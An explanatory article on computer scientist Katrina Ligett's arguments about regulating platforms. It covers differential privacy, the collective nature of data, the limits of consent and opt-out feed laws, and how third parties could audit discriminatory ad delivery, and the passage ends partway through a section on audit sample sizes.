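# Katrina Ligett's public arguments on regulating algorithms and personal data

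## Ligett's work across computer science and law

Katrina Ligett is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who studies data privacy and algorithmic fairness. Since about 2019 she has also written, mostly with legal scholars, about how governments should regulate platforms, meaning online services such as social networks and ad sellers that collect, analyse or act on data about people. In this work she examines whether a user's consent protects anyone, how an outsider could detect that a platform is showing job ads to men but hiding them from women, and what happens to privacy when many analyses draw on the same data.

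Ligett earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2009, spent two years at Cornell, and taught computer science and economics at Caltech from 2011 to 2017. Her staff biography at the Federmann Cyber Security Center lists her as a full professor working on data privacy, algorithmic fairness, machine learning theory and algorithmic game theory (the study of systems whose users each act in their own interest).

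Ligett headed the Hebrew University's programme on the Interfaces of Technology, Society and Networks, formerly called Internet & Society, from 2018 to 2023, according to a dated list of duties on *Katrina Ligett*, the university web page she maintains. Introductions to her older talks often describe her as its head, which is out of date. She remains on the programme's faculty and has directed the university's Federmann Center for the Study of Rationality since 2023. She joined the advisory board of OpenDP, a Harvard project on differential privacy, in 2020, and her staff biography, written after the spring of 2025, lists the role as current. She chaired the 2021 programme committee of the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing and became co-chair of its steering committee in 2025. She was general chair of the 2025 ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law. Since 2024 she has sat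 on an advisory committee on AI at Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology.

### Differential privacy, explained to economists

Ligett's first substantial attempt to reach readers outside computer science was *Privacy and Data-Based Research*, a 2014 article written with Ori Heffetz, then an economist at Cornell. It appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, whose readers were handling ever larger files of sensitive records. The article opens with a woman who has just found out that strangers could learn about her life from a published dataset: "I had no idea somebody was looking over my shoulder." It describes several such failures of anonymisation. Usually, someone publishes a file with the names removed, and someone else restores them by matching the remaining data against another source. The article then gives a mostly informal introduction to differential privacy,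 with applications to situations that working economists meet.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the result of an analysis. Kobbi Nissim, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and Ligett's most frequent partner in her policy work, introduced it in 2006 with Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith. The limit applies to the procedure that produces a result, whatever the published result looks like. A procedure satisfies it if

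Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

Here D is a dataset, and D′ is the same dataset except for one person's record. M is the analysis, which must include some deliberate randomness, so running it twice on the same data can give different answers. S is any set of possible answers, and Pr is the probability that the answer is in that set. The number e is about 2.718, and epsilon (ε) measures the privacy loss, so a smaller ε means more protection. The inequality must hold for every set of answers and every pair of datasets that differ in one person's record. Because either dataset can be D, one person's record can neither raise nor lower the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε.

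Suppose an analysis without your record has a 10 per cent chance of producing a result that would embarrass you. Including your record can raise that chance to at most about 11 per cent if ε is 0.1, or about 27 per cent if ε is 1. If ε is 5, the formula multiplies the original chance by 148, which gives a figure above 100 per cent and so sets no limit.

A survey question about drug use can be asked in a way that meets the condition. Each respondent tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has used the drug says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A single "yes" is weak evidence that the respondent has used the drug, but the researcher can still estimate the share of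 users, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 plus half the true share of users. If 40 per cent say "yes", the best estimate is that 30 per cent have used the drug.

If a trusted body already holds the true records, it can instead add random noise to the totals it publishes. One person changes a head count by at most one, so noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough to meet the condition. At ε = 0.1, the published count is off by ten people on average. That hardly matters for a city of a million, but it is a 20% error for a village of fifty.

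Differential privacy limits what an analyst can learn about you from adding your record to a dataset, but not what the analyst can learn about you from everyone else's records. This gap matters for everything Ligett has written about regulation since. *The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective to Address the Harms* (Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett, 2023) gives the example of a study which finds that disagreeable people are more prone to compulsive buying. Anyone who knows how you score on agreeableness can now guess at your shopping habits, even though you never took part. Protecting every participant with a small ε would have changed little about the finding or the guess. Statisticians want this property, since a study that taught nothing about non-participants would be worthless, but it is bad for a person hoping to stay unknown to a platform. The paper calls this the collective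 nature of data, meaning that data about some people reveal things about others, so no one alone controls what is known about them.

### Data co-ops and the case for joint work

In spring 2019 Ligett helped organise a semester on data privacy at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. A working group there discussed data co-ops, organisations that would manage their members' data or bargain over it for them. Ligett and Nissim followed the working group with a series of workshops, three of them in 2019 and the latest in Munich in March 2025.

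Yuval Shany, a law professor, was the third organiser of the December 2019 workshop in Jerusalem, and three officials from Israel's Ministry of Health took part. The Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's *Data Co-Ops Workshop*, a summary of the day, reports an opening talk under Ligett's name that comes closer than anything else to an argument for combining computer science and law. (The agenda lists Nissim as co-presenter, so the argument is presumably his too.) The talk begins with the technical hope that decentralisation could let people's data stay where it is, with no company gathering it in one place. But even with decentralisation, according to the talk, a platform could still manipulate people, individuals would have no more bargaining power than before, and society would get no more benefit from the data. The talk therefore proposes the co-op as a body that could use both data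 protection legislation and technical tools such as differential privacy.

Ligett made similar arguments in other talks from these years. In an abstract for a lecture at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, she wrote that recent technologies offer "(partial) solutions" to problems of surveillance, fairness and manipulation, and that the limits of technology open up research questions shared with law and economics. In June 2020, she and Nissim joined Anouk Ruhaak, a researcher on data trusts, on the RadicalxChange panel *Data Cooperatives in the Real World* to discuss the available tools for change. RadicalxChange is a foundation that drafted its own Data Freedom Act that year. Ligett made the same point in the title of a 2022 seminar at Princeton, *Data Privacy is Important, but it's not Enough*.

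The work Ligett has organised and co-written shows that she thinks computer scientists should work with lawyers, though she does not seem to have called on them to do so. Her reasoning is probably that mathematics can limit what an analysis reveals, but can't make a platform run that analysis or let anyone check the results. A statute can do both, provided its drafters know what to ask for.

The nearest thing to an op-ed is *We Need to Focus on How Our Data Is Used* (Ligett and Nissim, 2023), a three-page article in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. The magazine's readers are mostly computer scientists. Ligett's list of duties includes no testimony to a legislature or formal submission to a government, though there may have been some. The list does include other work advising governments, on the Israeli ministry's AI committee and, from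 2014 to 2017, in a study group on information science and technology at DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), describe the field this work belongs to and set out the purpose of the Symposium on Computer Science and Law. Their central requirement, which they call the intersection rule, treats the "and" in the symposium's name as a logical "and". A paper must combine rigorous computer science with rigorous legal analysis and get further than either could alone, but it need not be new in either discipline. For example, lawyers and engineers may each have solved their half of a problem, and the research is to find out whether the two solutions are compatible.

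One of their examples concerns differential privacy. European data protection law expects anonymous data to prevent the "singling out" of individuals, but does not define the phrase precisely. Aloni Cohen and Nissim turned it into a mathematical condition. They proved that any differentially private release meets the condition, and that k-anonymity, an older technique that makes each record look the same as at least k − 1 others on chosen attributes, may fail it. An EU advisory body had told companies that k-anonymity removed the risk of singling out.

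Feigenbaum and Weitzner distinguish work of that kind, which makes a precise and testable claim about whether a system complies with a law, from general guidance to legislators, judges and designers. Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett's article, which first appeared in short form at the 2022 symposium, is guidance. It describes how platforms learn from data and sets out for legislators what a useful transparency law would have to contain, without proving anything about a particular system. Feigenbaum and Weitzner do not include it among their ten illustrative papers, though they say their list is not exhaustive. Ligett's later contributions to the symposium include a 2024 paper with Tomer Shadmy on decentralised AI and a 2025 paper on data as a rival good, meaning that one use of it leaves less for others.

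An obvious weakness of guidance is that its audience can ignore it. Feigenbaum and Weitzner note that the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring websites to verify their users' ages, after computer scientists had explained at length what such checks would do to privacy. They conclude that researchers will have to stay in these debates for longer. They might also have concluded that being right about the technology is less decisive than computer scientists tend to hope, since a court may accept their warning and still think the law is worth the loss of privacy.

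### Outgoing and incoming vectors

Most of Ligett's joint writing on platforms relies on a distinction between the "outgoing vector", the flow of data about people from users to platforms, and the "incoming vector", the flow of content from platforms to users. *The Collective Aspect of 'Incoming Vector' Personalization*, a project blog post from the Federmann Cyber Security Center, credits the term "outgoing vector" to Ligett.

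The outgoing vector includes more than the data people knowingly hand over. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues count likes, group memberships, comments on friends' posts, and visits to other websites. A page with a Facebook "like" button reports the visit to Facebook whether or not the visitor clicks the button. Phones add locations, and data brokers add shopping habits and credit scores. The incoming vector includes advertisements, the posts in a feed and their order, notifications, old photos shown again as "memories", and suggestions of groups to join. Personalisation means choosing all this for each user based on data about that user and others.

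The blog post follows an invented user called Jane, who looks up healthy quiche recipes on YouTube, joins a Facebook group about healthy living and posts pictures of salads on Instagram. The platforms compare her with people who have done similar things, and begin to show her health food ads, exercise videos and similar groups. Each click gives the platforms new data, and the next round of content fits her, or the platform's profile of her, a little more closely. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues call this a feedback loop. Platforms have a commercial reason to keep the loop going, because more time on the service means more data and better-targeted advertising.

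The loop describes how the business works, but doesn't by itself show that anyone comes to harm. The paper acknowledges that researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect on political polarisation. It cites one study that found polarisation strongest among Americans over seventy-five, who use social media least.

The distinction is useful for showing what existing law focuses on. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues treat privacy as mainly a matter of the outgoing vector, meaning who collects data and who else gets them. The harms that worry them most, such as manipulation and discriminatory advertising, come through the incoming vector. The line isn't perfectly clean, because European data protection law also restricts the purposes for which a company may use data, and Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues accept that this covers some incoming content.

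Notice and consent is the most familiar of the legal tools aimed at the outgoing vector. It allows a company to use personal data once it has told people its practices and they have agreed. Usually the notice is a privacy policy or terms of service, people agree by clicking, and a user who dislikes one clause can only accept the whole text or go without the service. The rule's place in the law varies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy statute, consent is one of several grounds for processing data; another is the company's own "legitimate interests". The regulation forbids processing sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, and explicit consent is one of the exceptions.

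Under any of these versions, Jane decides about her own data, usually on the day she signs up. What she sees a year later also depends on data from many other people, each of whom clicked on their own notice.

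## Consent and opt-out rules for personalised feeds

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues make the familiar objection to notice and consent that people agree without really choosing. People rarely read terms of service, often misunderstand them when they do, cannot negotiate changes, and cannot easily do without the large platforms. Their less familiar objection is that data is collective, so a platform can use other people's data to infer the facts a person withholds, even if that person reads all the terms, understands them and refuses.

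There is strong evidence for the familiar complaint that people can't realistically read privacy policies. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading every privacy policy they agreed to in a year would cost users $781 billion in lost productivity. Since users can't change the terms, skipping them is sensible. In *Technical Implementation and Human Impact of Internet Privacy Regulations*, Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues (2023) reviewed 270 computer science papers on privacy law and found a strong case for alternatives to "privacy self-management", which leaves people to protect themselves by exercising their rights against each company in turn. They warn against applying particular results to other countries, since 87 per cent of the papers studied the EU's GDPR, but they think the general conclusion holds. The claim that people cannot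 leave a platform is weaker. It applies more to a parent whose child's school posts its notices on Facebook than to someone who watches short videos to pass the time.

Lawmakers could try to make consent more genuine, with shorter notices or a ban on take-it-or-leave-it terms. None of this would stop inference.

### What a platform learns from other people

In *Privacy Dependencies* (2020), Solon Barocas and Karen Levy described three ways one person's data can reveal something about another: through ties, similarity and difference. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues illustrate them with two invented people, Alice and Bob.

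Alice can reveal information about Bob through social, physical or electronic ties. She uploads a party photo, and the platform learns that Bob was there. Her video doorbell records him when he visits. When she installs Messenger, she may give Facebook her whole contact list, perhaps without realising it. If enough of Bob's friends join, Facebook can map his social circle even though he has told it nothing and would rather avoid it.

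A platform can use one person's data to make guesses about a similar person, even if the two have no contact. For example, a platform learns Alice's shopping habits and some of her personal attributes. When a woman with similar attributes joins, the platform can offer her what Alice bought. If the newcomer shops as Alice does, the platform can also infer that she may share some commercially important attribute. Platforms guess users' gender in much the same way, by finding patterns among people who stated theirs and applying them to people who did not.

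Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues give no separate example for difference. Suppose a car insurer offers a discount to anyone who accepts a tracking device, and most careful drivers accept. Their consent lets the insurer treat Bob's refusal as a sign that he drives badly.

The Federmann Cyber Security Center blog post about Jane and her quiche recipes also retells a well-known story about the American retailer Target. Target used many women's purchases to build a model that could identify pregnant customers, and it sent pregnancy-related coupons to a high-school student who had not told her parents.

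Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that no single individual can decide to withhold her data from platforms. Target needed the student's own purchases before it could compare her with anyone. It is hard for a platform to fit a person into a pattern if neither she nor her friends give it any data. Inferences are also guesses. If 60 per cent of the customers who buy a certain set of products are pregnant, a shop that sends coupons to all of them will be wrong about four in ten. Refusing to share data can therefore make a platform's inferences about a person less accurate, but it can't guarantee that any particular fact stays hidden, and a wrong guess can also do harm.

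The legal theory behind this part of the argument comes from an earlier paper, Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). Viljoen argues that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people in a population relate to one another, and that rights people exercise individually cannot represent everyone this affects. Viljoen objects on these grounds to both schemes that would pay people for their data and laws that would strengthen their personal rights over it, since both leave the decision with the individual.

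Viljoen treats the inequality that data use can produce as a harm in itself, and wants democratic institutions to decide which uses are legitimate. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues draw on this account, but their remedy is to let a third party see what platforms show to whom.

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, had made a similar point about opt-outs in *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* (2021), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. She argues that users cannot stop companies from drawing inferences that replace the data they declined to give. She adds that it is unclear what withdrawing consent would mean once a company has trained a model on the data.

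### The Filter Bubble Transparency Act

A filter bubble is a feed that keeps confirming what its user already believes. Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, first introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2019 to give Americans a way to avoid such feeds. According to his office's *Thune, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Internet Platform Transparency* (2021), the 2021 version would have covered platforms that collect data from more than a million users and take in more than $50 million a year.

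Such a platform would have to tell users that it selects content with an "opaque algorithm", meaning one that draws inferences from data about them. It would also have to offer a version that runs on an "input-transparent" algorithm, and let users switch easily between the two. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, would enforce both requirements and could seek civil penalties for knowing violations.

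Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that people would not leave the bubble if the alternative feed still showed posts from friends, groups and pages. According to ModernAction's *Kids Online Safety Act*, a summary of the bill that now contains Thune's proposal, the alternative feed could use data that users provide directly, such as search terms, subscriptions and the accounts they follow, so friends' posts would stay in the feed.

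Suppose Alice switches to the input-transparent feed and Bob, whom she follows, does not. The platform predicts that an angry political video will hold Bob's attention and puts it at the top of his feed. Bob watches and shares it. Alice's feed shows her everything Bob shares, newest first, so she sees the video too. The platform has used no inference about Alice and has complied with the bill, but its algorithm has affected what she sees. To avoid this, she would have to unfollow everyone who kept the personalised version.

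If Alice switches, the platform can no longer search thousands of available posts for the one her profile suggests she will find hardest to resist. The opt-out therefore helps protect her from a platform that exploits her particular weaknesses, but it does much less to address the worry that gave the bill its name, which is that she and her friends all see the same side of every argument.

The bill has come close to passing but has not become law. The Senate approved it in July 2024, as Thune's office announced at the time, but the House did not vote on it. It returned in May 2025 as Title II of the Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved that bill on 5 August 2026, according to the office's press release *Thune's Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee* (2026).

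The main obstacle is another part of the same bill, a "duty of care" that would require platforms to prevent certain harms to minors. In June 2026 the House passed its own child-safety package without that duty, by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass its bill by unanimous consent that autumn, Senator Rand Paul objected. On 9 October, Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) described the two chambers as still divided, with members of each calling the duty of care a red line.

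### Consent to experiments

Platforms constantly test different versions of their feeds on users. In the best-known test, Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. They published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. Facebook's software withheld a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users and a share of those containing negative words from others. It withheld a similar share of posts at random from control groups.

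People who saw fewer positive posts went on to write slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. Even the largest effect was only about 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly one word in every thousand a person wrote.

The study caused an outcry mainly because nobody had asked the users whether they wanted to take part. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock wrote that people had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they signed up. Kashmir Hill then reported in *Forbes* that Facebook had added "research" to that policy four months after the experiment. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, apologised for how the company had communicated the study but not for running it.

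The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act, or DETOUR Act, would have required large platforms to get users' informed consent before running psychological or behavioural experiments on them, and to disclose the experiments regularly. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced it in 2019 and 2021, and again in July 2023, when Warner's office published *Warner, Fischer Lead Bipartisan Reintroduction of Legislation to Ban Manipulative 'Dark Patterns'* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, lists the 2023 version as defunct in its entry *DETOUR Act*.

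Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues object that the bill would miss similar testing that falls outside the "psychological or behavioral" label. They add that Alice could refuse to take part and still see posts that Bob had interacted with as part of an experiment, because platforms base her recommendations partly on what her contacts view. This second objection is weaker than it seems, because consent to research is meant to protect the person the researcher acts on, not to control every later effect. A vaccine trial also affects people who never enrolled, since participants may infect fewer of their neighbours, but few people would conclude that doctors needn't ask the participants for consent.

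### The European option of a feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires a similar opt-out. Article 27 requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that selects and orders content. Article 38 also requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite these rules as Article 29, their number in the original proposal. The largest platforms have had to comply since August 2023.

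In a 2021 opinion on the proposal, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, warned that users would struggle to find or understand the explanation that Article 27 places in the terms and conditions. It recommended presenting the explanation separately.

Platforms can also make the Article 38 option tiresome to use. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the personalised feed after they had chosen another. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choices. A lasting setting is an improvement, but it still applies only to the user who chooses it.

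A feed without profiling might consist of posts from accounts the user follows. If Alice follows Bob, she still sees what his algorithm recommended to him when he shares it. Or the feed might show whatever is popular. When European users switch off personalisation, for example, TikTok offers them videos that are popular where they live and around the world. But those videos become popular among people who mostly keep personalisation on, so the algorithm influences that feed too.

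Friends also matter less on feeds than they did when Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues wrote. In his November 2025 ruling in the US government's antitrust case against Meta, Judge James Boasberg noted that Americans spend only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent on Instagram, viewing content from friends. The collective nature of data matters just as much when a feed is full of strangers' videos, but critics of opt-outs now need to say more about popularity and less about what friends share.

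### Experiments that changed people's feeds

In the largest study of what happens when people stop using a personalised feed, academics working with Meta randomly assigned consenting users either to their usual feed or to one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment lasted three months during the 2020 US election and included 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported the results in 2023 in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

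People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes barely changed, and the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. In a companion study of 23,377 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third and again found no measurable effect on attitudes.

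These results count against the idea that a chronological feed is a cleaner one. They are also dated, because they come from a version of Facebook that relied more on friends' posts. The comparison was not quite with Facebook's normal algorithm, either. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, while the experiment was running.

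More recent work on X, formerly Twitter, has found that ranking can affect attitudes, at least in the short run. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign and gave them a browser extension that rearranged their feeds without X's cooperation. For ten days, it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes either up or down. Warmth towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, rising among people who saw less of this content and falling among those who saw more. But the extension targeted one kind of content, and switching off profiling might not have the same effect.

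Germain Gauthier and colleagues came closer to testing an opt-out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted towards conservative positions on several issues. For example, they became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise the issues that Republicans stress. Users switched to the chronological feed showed no comparable change, and neither switch significantly affected partisanship or hostility between the parties.

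The researchers explain the difference by saying that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This is a problem for opt-out rules, for a reason Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues did not give. An input-transparent feed may use the accounts someone follows, on the theory that the user chose them freely. But if the algorithm suggested those accounts, it can keep influencing the feed long after the user has switched it off.

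Even a flawless version of these experiments would leave a large question open, because all of them changed the feeds of a small number of individuals while almost everyone else's stayed the same. Write Y(own feed, others' feeds) for some outcome, such as a person's hostility towards the other party. An experiment that moves people to a chronological feed estimates

Y(chronological, personalised) − Y(personalised, personalised)

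A law that moved everyone to a chronological feed would instead produce

Y(chronological, chronological) − Y(personalised, personalised)

Changing every feed could have very different effects from changing the feeds of scattered individuals. If every feed changed, Bob might never see the angry video or send it to Alice, and its maker might decide that angry videos were no longer worth making. An experiment on scattered individuals cannot detect any of this. Researchers could instead change the feeds of whole towns or friendship groups, but people have contacts outside any group, and platforms have little reason to volunteer.

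These experiments resemble an opt-out right that only a few people use. The null results from 2020 are therefore fairly good evidence that such a right would have had little effect on the political attitudes of the people who used it, but they are poor evidence that personalisation does no political harm.

### Three objections from privacy law

Meg Leta Jones and Margot Kaminski argue in *An American's Guide to the GDPR* (2021) that European law does not rest mainly on individual consent. They say the GDPR is equally about making companies manage risk and comply with duties that apply whether or not a user has consented. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues acknowledge this disagreement in a footnote. If Jones and Kaminski are right, the failure of consent is not enough to show that European data protection fails.

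Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues are right about the structure of the regulation, but consent matters more for advertising than for many other uses. Bambauer (2024) notes in *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law* that the European Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that Meta could not justify personalised advertising as a "legitimate interest". Personalised advertising, the business that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues worry about, therefore depends heavily on consent.

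Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, agrees that consent works badly, but warned in 2013 that rules forcing particular privacy choices on people might be too paternalistic. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he calls most privacy consent a fiction but would not abolish it, because some people want to trade their data for a discount or have their location tracked. As a compromise, he proposes treating consent as a weak, revocable licence. A company that relied on consent would have to obtain it appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally and avoid unreasonable risks.

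Loyalty to users is a good answer to the problem of unread terms, since it would give some protection even to a person who clicks without reading. It answers the problem of inference less completely, because loyalty to Alice, who clicked, does not obviously protect Bob, who did not. The charge of paternalism is also weaker for inference, because stopping Alice from giving away facts about Bob protects him rather than her.

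Bambauer would go further and stop making the lawfulness of data use depend on consent. A right to refuse each use treats data as property, and property rules suit things whose owners know how best to use them and can do so without causing much trouble for others. Bambauer thinks personal data rarely meet those conditions. She would have courts, legislators or regulators define zones of privacy, where certain uses are always wrong, and safe harbours, where companies may use data without asking.

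Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues could accept much of that diagnosis, since Alice's control over "her" data also gives her control over facts about Bob. But an official can only draw the zones well if someone knows which uses cause harm. If the harm is that a user was never shown an ad, the user and the official may both be unaware of it.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues say consent could still work if people could make choices with real consequences, including which kinds of personalisation to allow. People would need more than one viable option, a process that did not burden them too much, and a meaningful understanding of what each option would lead to. The authors would still want a third party to monitor platforms as long as the platforms' incentives stay the same.

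The conditions are sensible but hard to meet together, because explaining the consequences properly takes time, which makes choosing more burdensome. They also mostly address the complaint that people agree without choosing. Even if a platform met them all and Alice made a free, easy and well-informed choice, Bob would still have no say in what her choice revealed about him.

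## Detecting discriminatory ads without exposing users' data

US law prohibits discrimination in job and housing ads, but a man who sees a job ad on Facebook can't tell that Facebook showed it mostly to men. To prove discrimination, someone has to compare what many people saw.

Drawing on work by Pauline Kim and Sharion Scott, Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues describe three ways an employer's choice of audience can discriminate. The crudest is to use a protected trait as a criterion, for example by asking Facebook to show an ad only to men aged eighteen to forty. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that housing advertisers could exclude users with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "affinity". Facebook promised changes, but a year later ProPublica found that discriminatory targeting was still possible.

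An employer can also choose a neutral-looking criterion, such as postcode in a segregated city, that stands in for a protected trait. Or it can give Facebook a list of its current staff and ask for a "lookalike audience" of similar users. If the staff are mostly white men, the audience probably will be too. Kim and Scott think there is a strong case that civil rights law already forbids the open use of protected traits. Proxies and lookalike audiences are harder to investigate because regulators and watchdogs rarely have the evidence.

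### What audits of ad delivery found

Discrimination can arise even if the advertiser chooses a neutral audience, because the platform still decides which members of that audience see the ad. Meta, which owns Facebook, holds an auction among ads whenever it has a space to fill. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

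total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. If Meta's software predicts that men are more likely than women to click on ads for forestry work, men will see more of those ads. Prices can also skew who sees an ad. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that ads for careers in science and engineering reached fewer women than men because women are a prized audience and cost more to reach.

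Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2019 by buying ads. They advertised different kinds of job to the same audience and compared who saw each ad. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72 per cent white and 90 per cent male, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 per cent female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75 per cent Black. Facebook tells advertisers where their audience lives but not its race, so the researchers inferred race from location. To do this, they used North Carolina's public voter records to build lists of Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others.

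Differences in qualifications could explain some of the gender gap in who sees a job ad, for example if more men are qualified for lumber work. In 2021 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested this by pairing ads for jobs with similar requirements. One pair advertised delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are mostly women. Facebook still showed the ad for the job with more male workers to a larger share of men than its pair. They found no such skew on LinkedIn.

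These experiments are good evidence about the algorithm, because the researchers controlled almost everything else. But Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues point out that each takes a lot of work and covers one question at one moment. The researchers also had to buy the ads they studied, so they learned little about who saw real employers' ads.

### Why publishing the ads is not enough

Several lawmakers have tried to make platforms publish the ads they carry. The Honest Ads Act, a US bill introduced in 2017 after Russian interference in the 2016 election, would have created public databases of political ads. Each entry would have included "a description of the audience targeted by the advertisement". The bill, which did not pass, did not cover job ads. The databases would have recorded the audience the advertiser requested but nothing about the people who saw the ad.

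The EU's Digital Services Act covers all kinds of ads. Article 39 requires the largest platforms to publish each ad with its main targeting criteria and the total number of people it reached. Suppose an employer targets a job ad at all adults in Lyon and it reaches 40,000 people. The required entry would be the same whether 20,000 of them were women or 2,000. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues made this objection to the draft law, and it also applies to the final text. Meta's ad library goes beyond the legal minimum and breaks down EU audiences by age and gender. That breakdown would show the gender gap in the Lyon example, but not a gap by ethnicity or religion.

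An American bill, the Social Media DATA Act of 2021, came closer to what the authors want. It would have given academic researchers and the Federal Trade Commission the demographics of the audience each ad reached. The authors' remaining complaint is that it deals mainly with ads, although platforms personalise many other things.

### The collective perspective

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose a "collective perspective," in which a third party would continuously see how users' data correlate with what platforms show them, across a large representative population. The third party would need to observe many people because discrimination is a difference between groups. It would also need to link users' data to the ads they see, because a list of ads doesn't identify who received them, and to keep watching, because platforms keep changing their algorithms.

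The third party could get its information from platforms, from users, or by acting as an intermediary between them. Legislation would have to require platforms to cooperate. It might also have to protect people who install software that records what they see, since platforms' terms of service restrict this. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of three New York University researchers who were studying political ads, saying that their automated tools broke its terms and put privacy at risk.

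Under the proposal, the law would also limit the third party's ability to share the data or anything derived from them, whether or not for profit, and require it to use statistical and cryptographic methods that minimize its own access to sensitive data. A strict limit on sharing would prevent the third party from publishing even a finding about housing ads, because that finding is derived from the data. A workable statute would need an exception for aggregate results.

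Investigators also can't tell from correlations alone what caused a gap. If fewer women than men see a job ad, the employer may have asked for men, the algorithm may have favoured them, or women may have spent less time on the platform that week. To find out which, investigators would still need the advertiser's instructions or an experiment like Ali's. The collective perspective would be most useful for showing them where to look.

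### How many people an audit needs

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues say the number of people could range from dozens to hundreds of thousands, depending partly on how subtle the discrimination is. The figures that follow are an illustration and do not come from their article. Suppose a housing ad reaches 10 per cent of white users and 8 per cent of Black users. An auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of people needed from each group is about

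n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two display rates. This gives about 3,200. If the ad reached only 5 per cent of Black users, about 430 from each group would be enough. Checking many ads takes more people, because some gaps will appear by chance. An auditor who checks a hundred ads, and wants to keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5 per cent, needs about 7,600 per group to detect the smaller gap.

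In the setup described so far, the auditor knows exactly who saw the ad. With local differential privacy, each person's device adds randomness to its answer before sending it, so the auditor cannot be certain who saw the ad. The simplest method is randomised response, as in the coin-toss survey about drug use. At ε = 1, each phone has a probability of e/(1 + e), or 73.1 per cent, of reporting truthfully whether it displayed the ad, and otherwise it reports the opposite.

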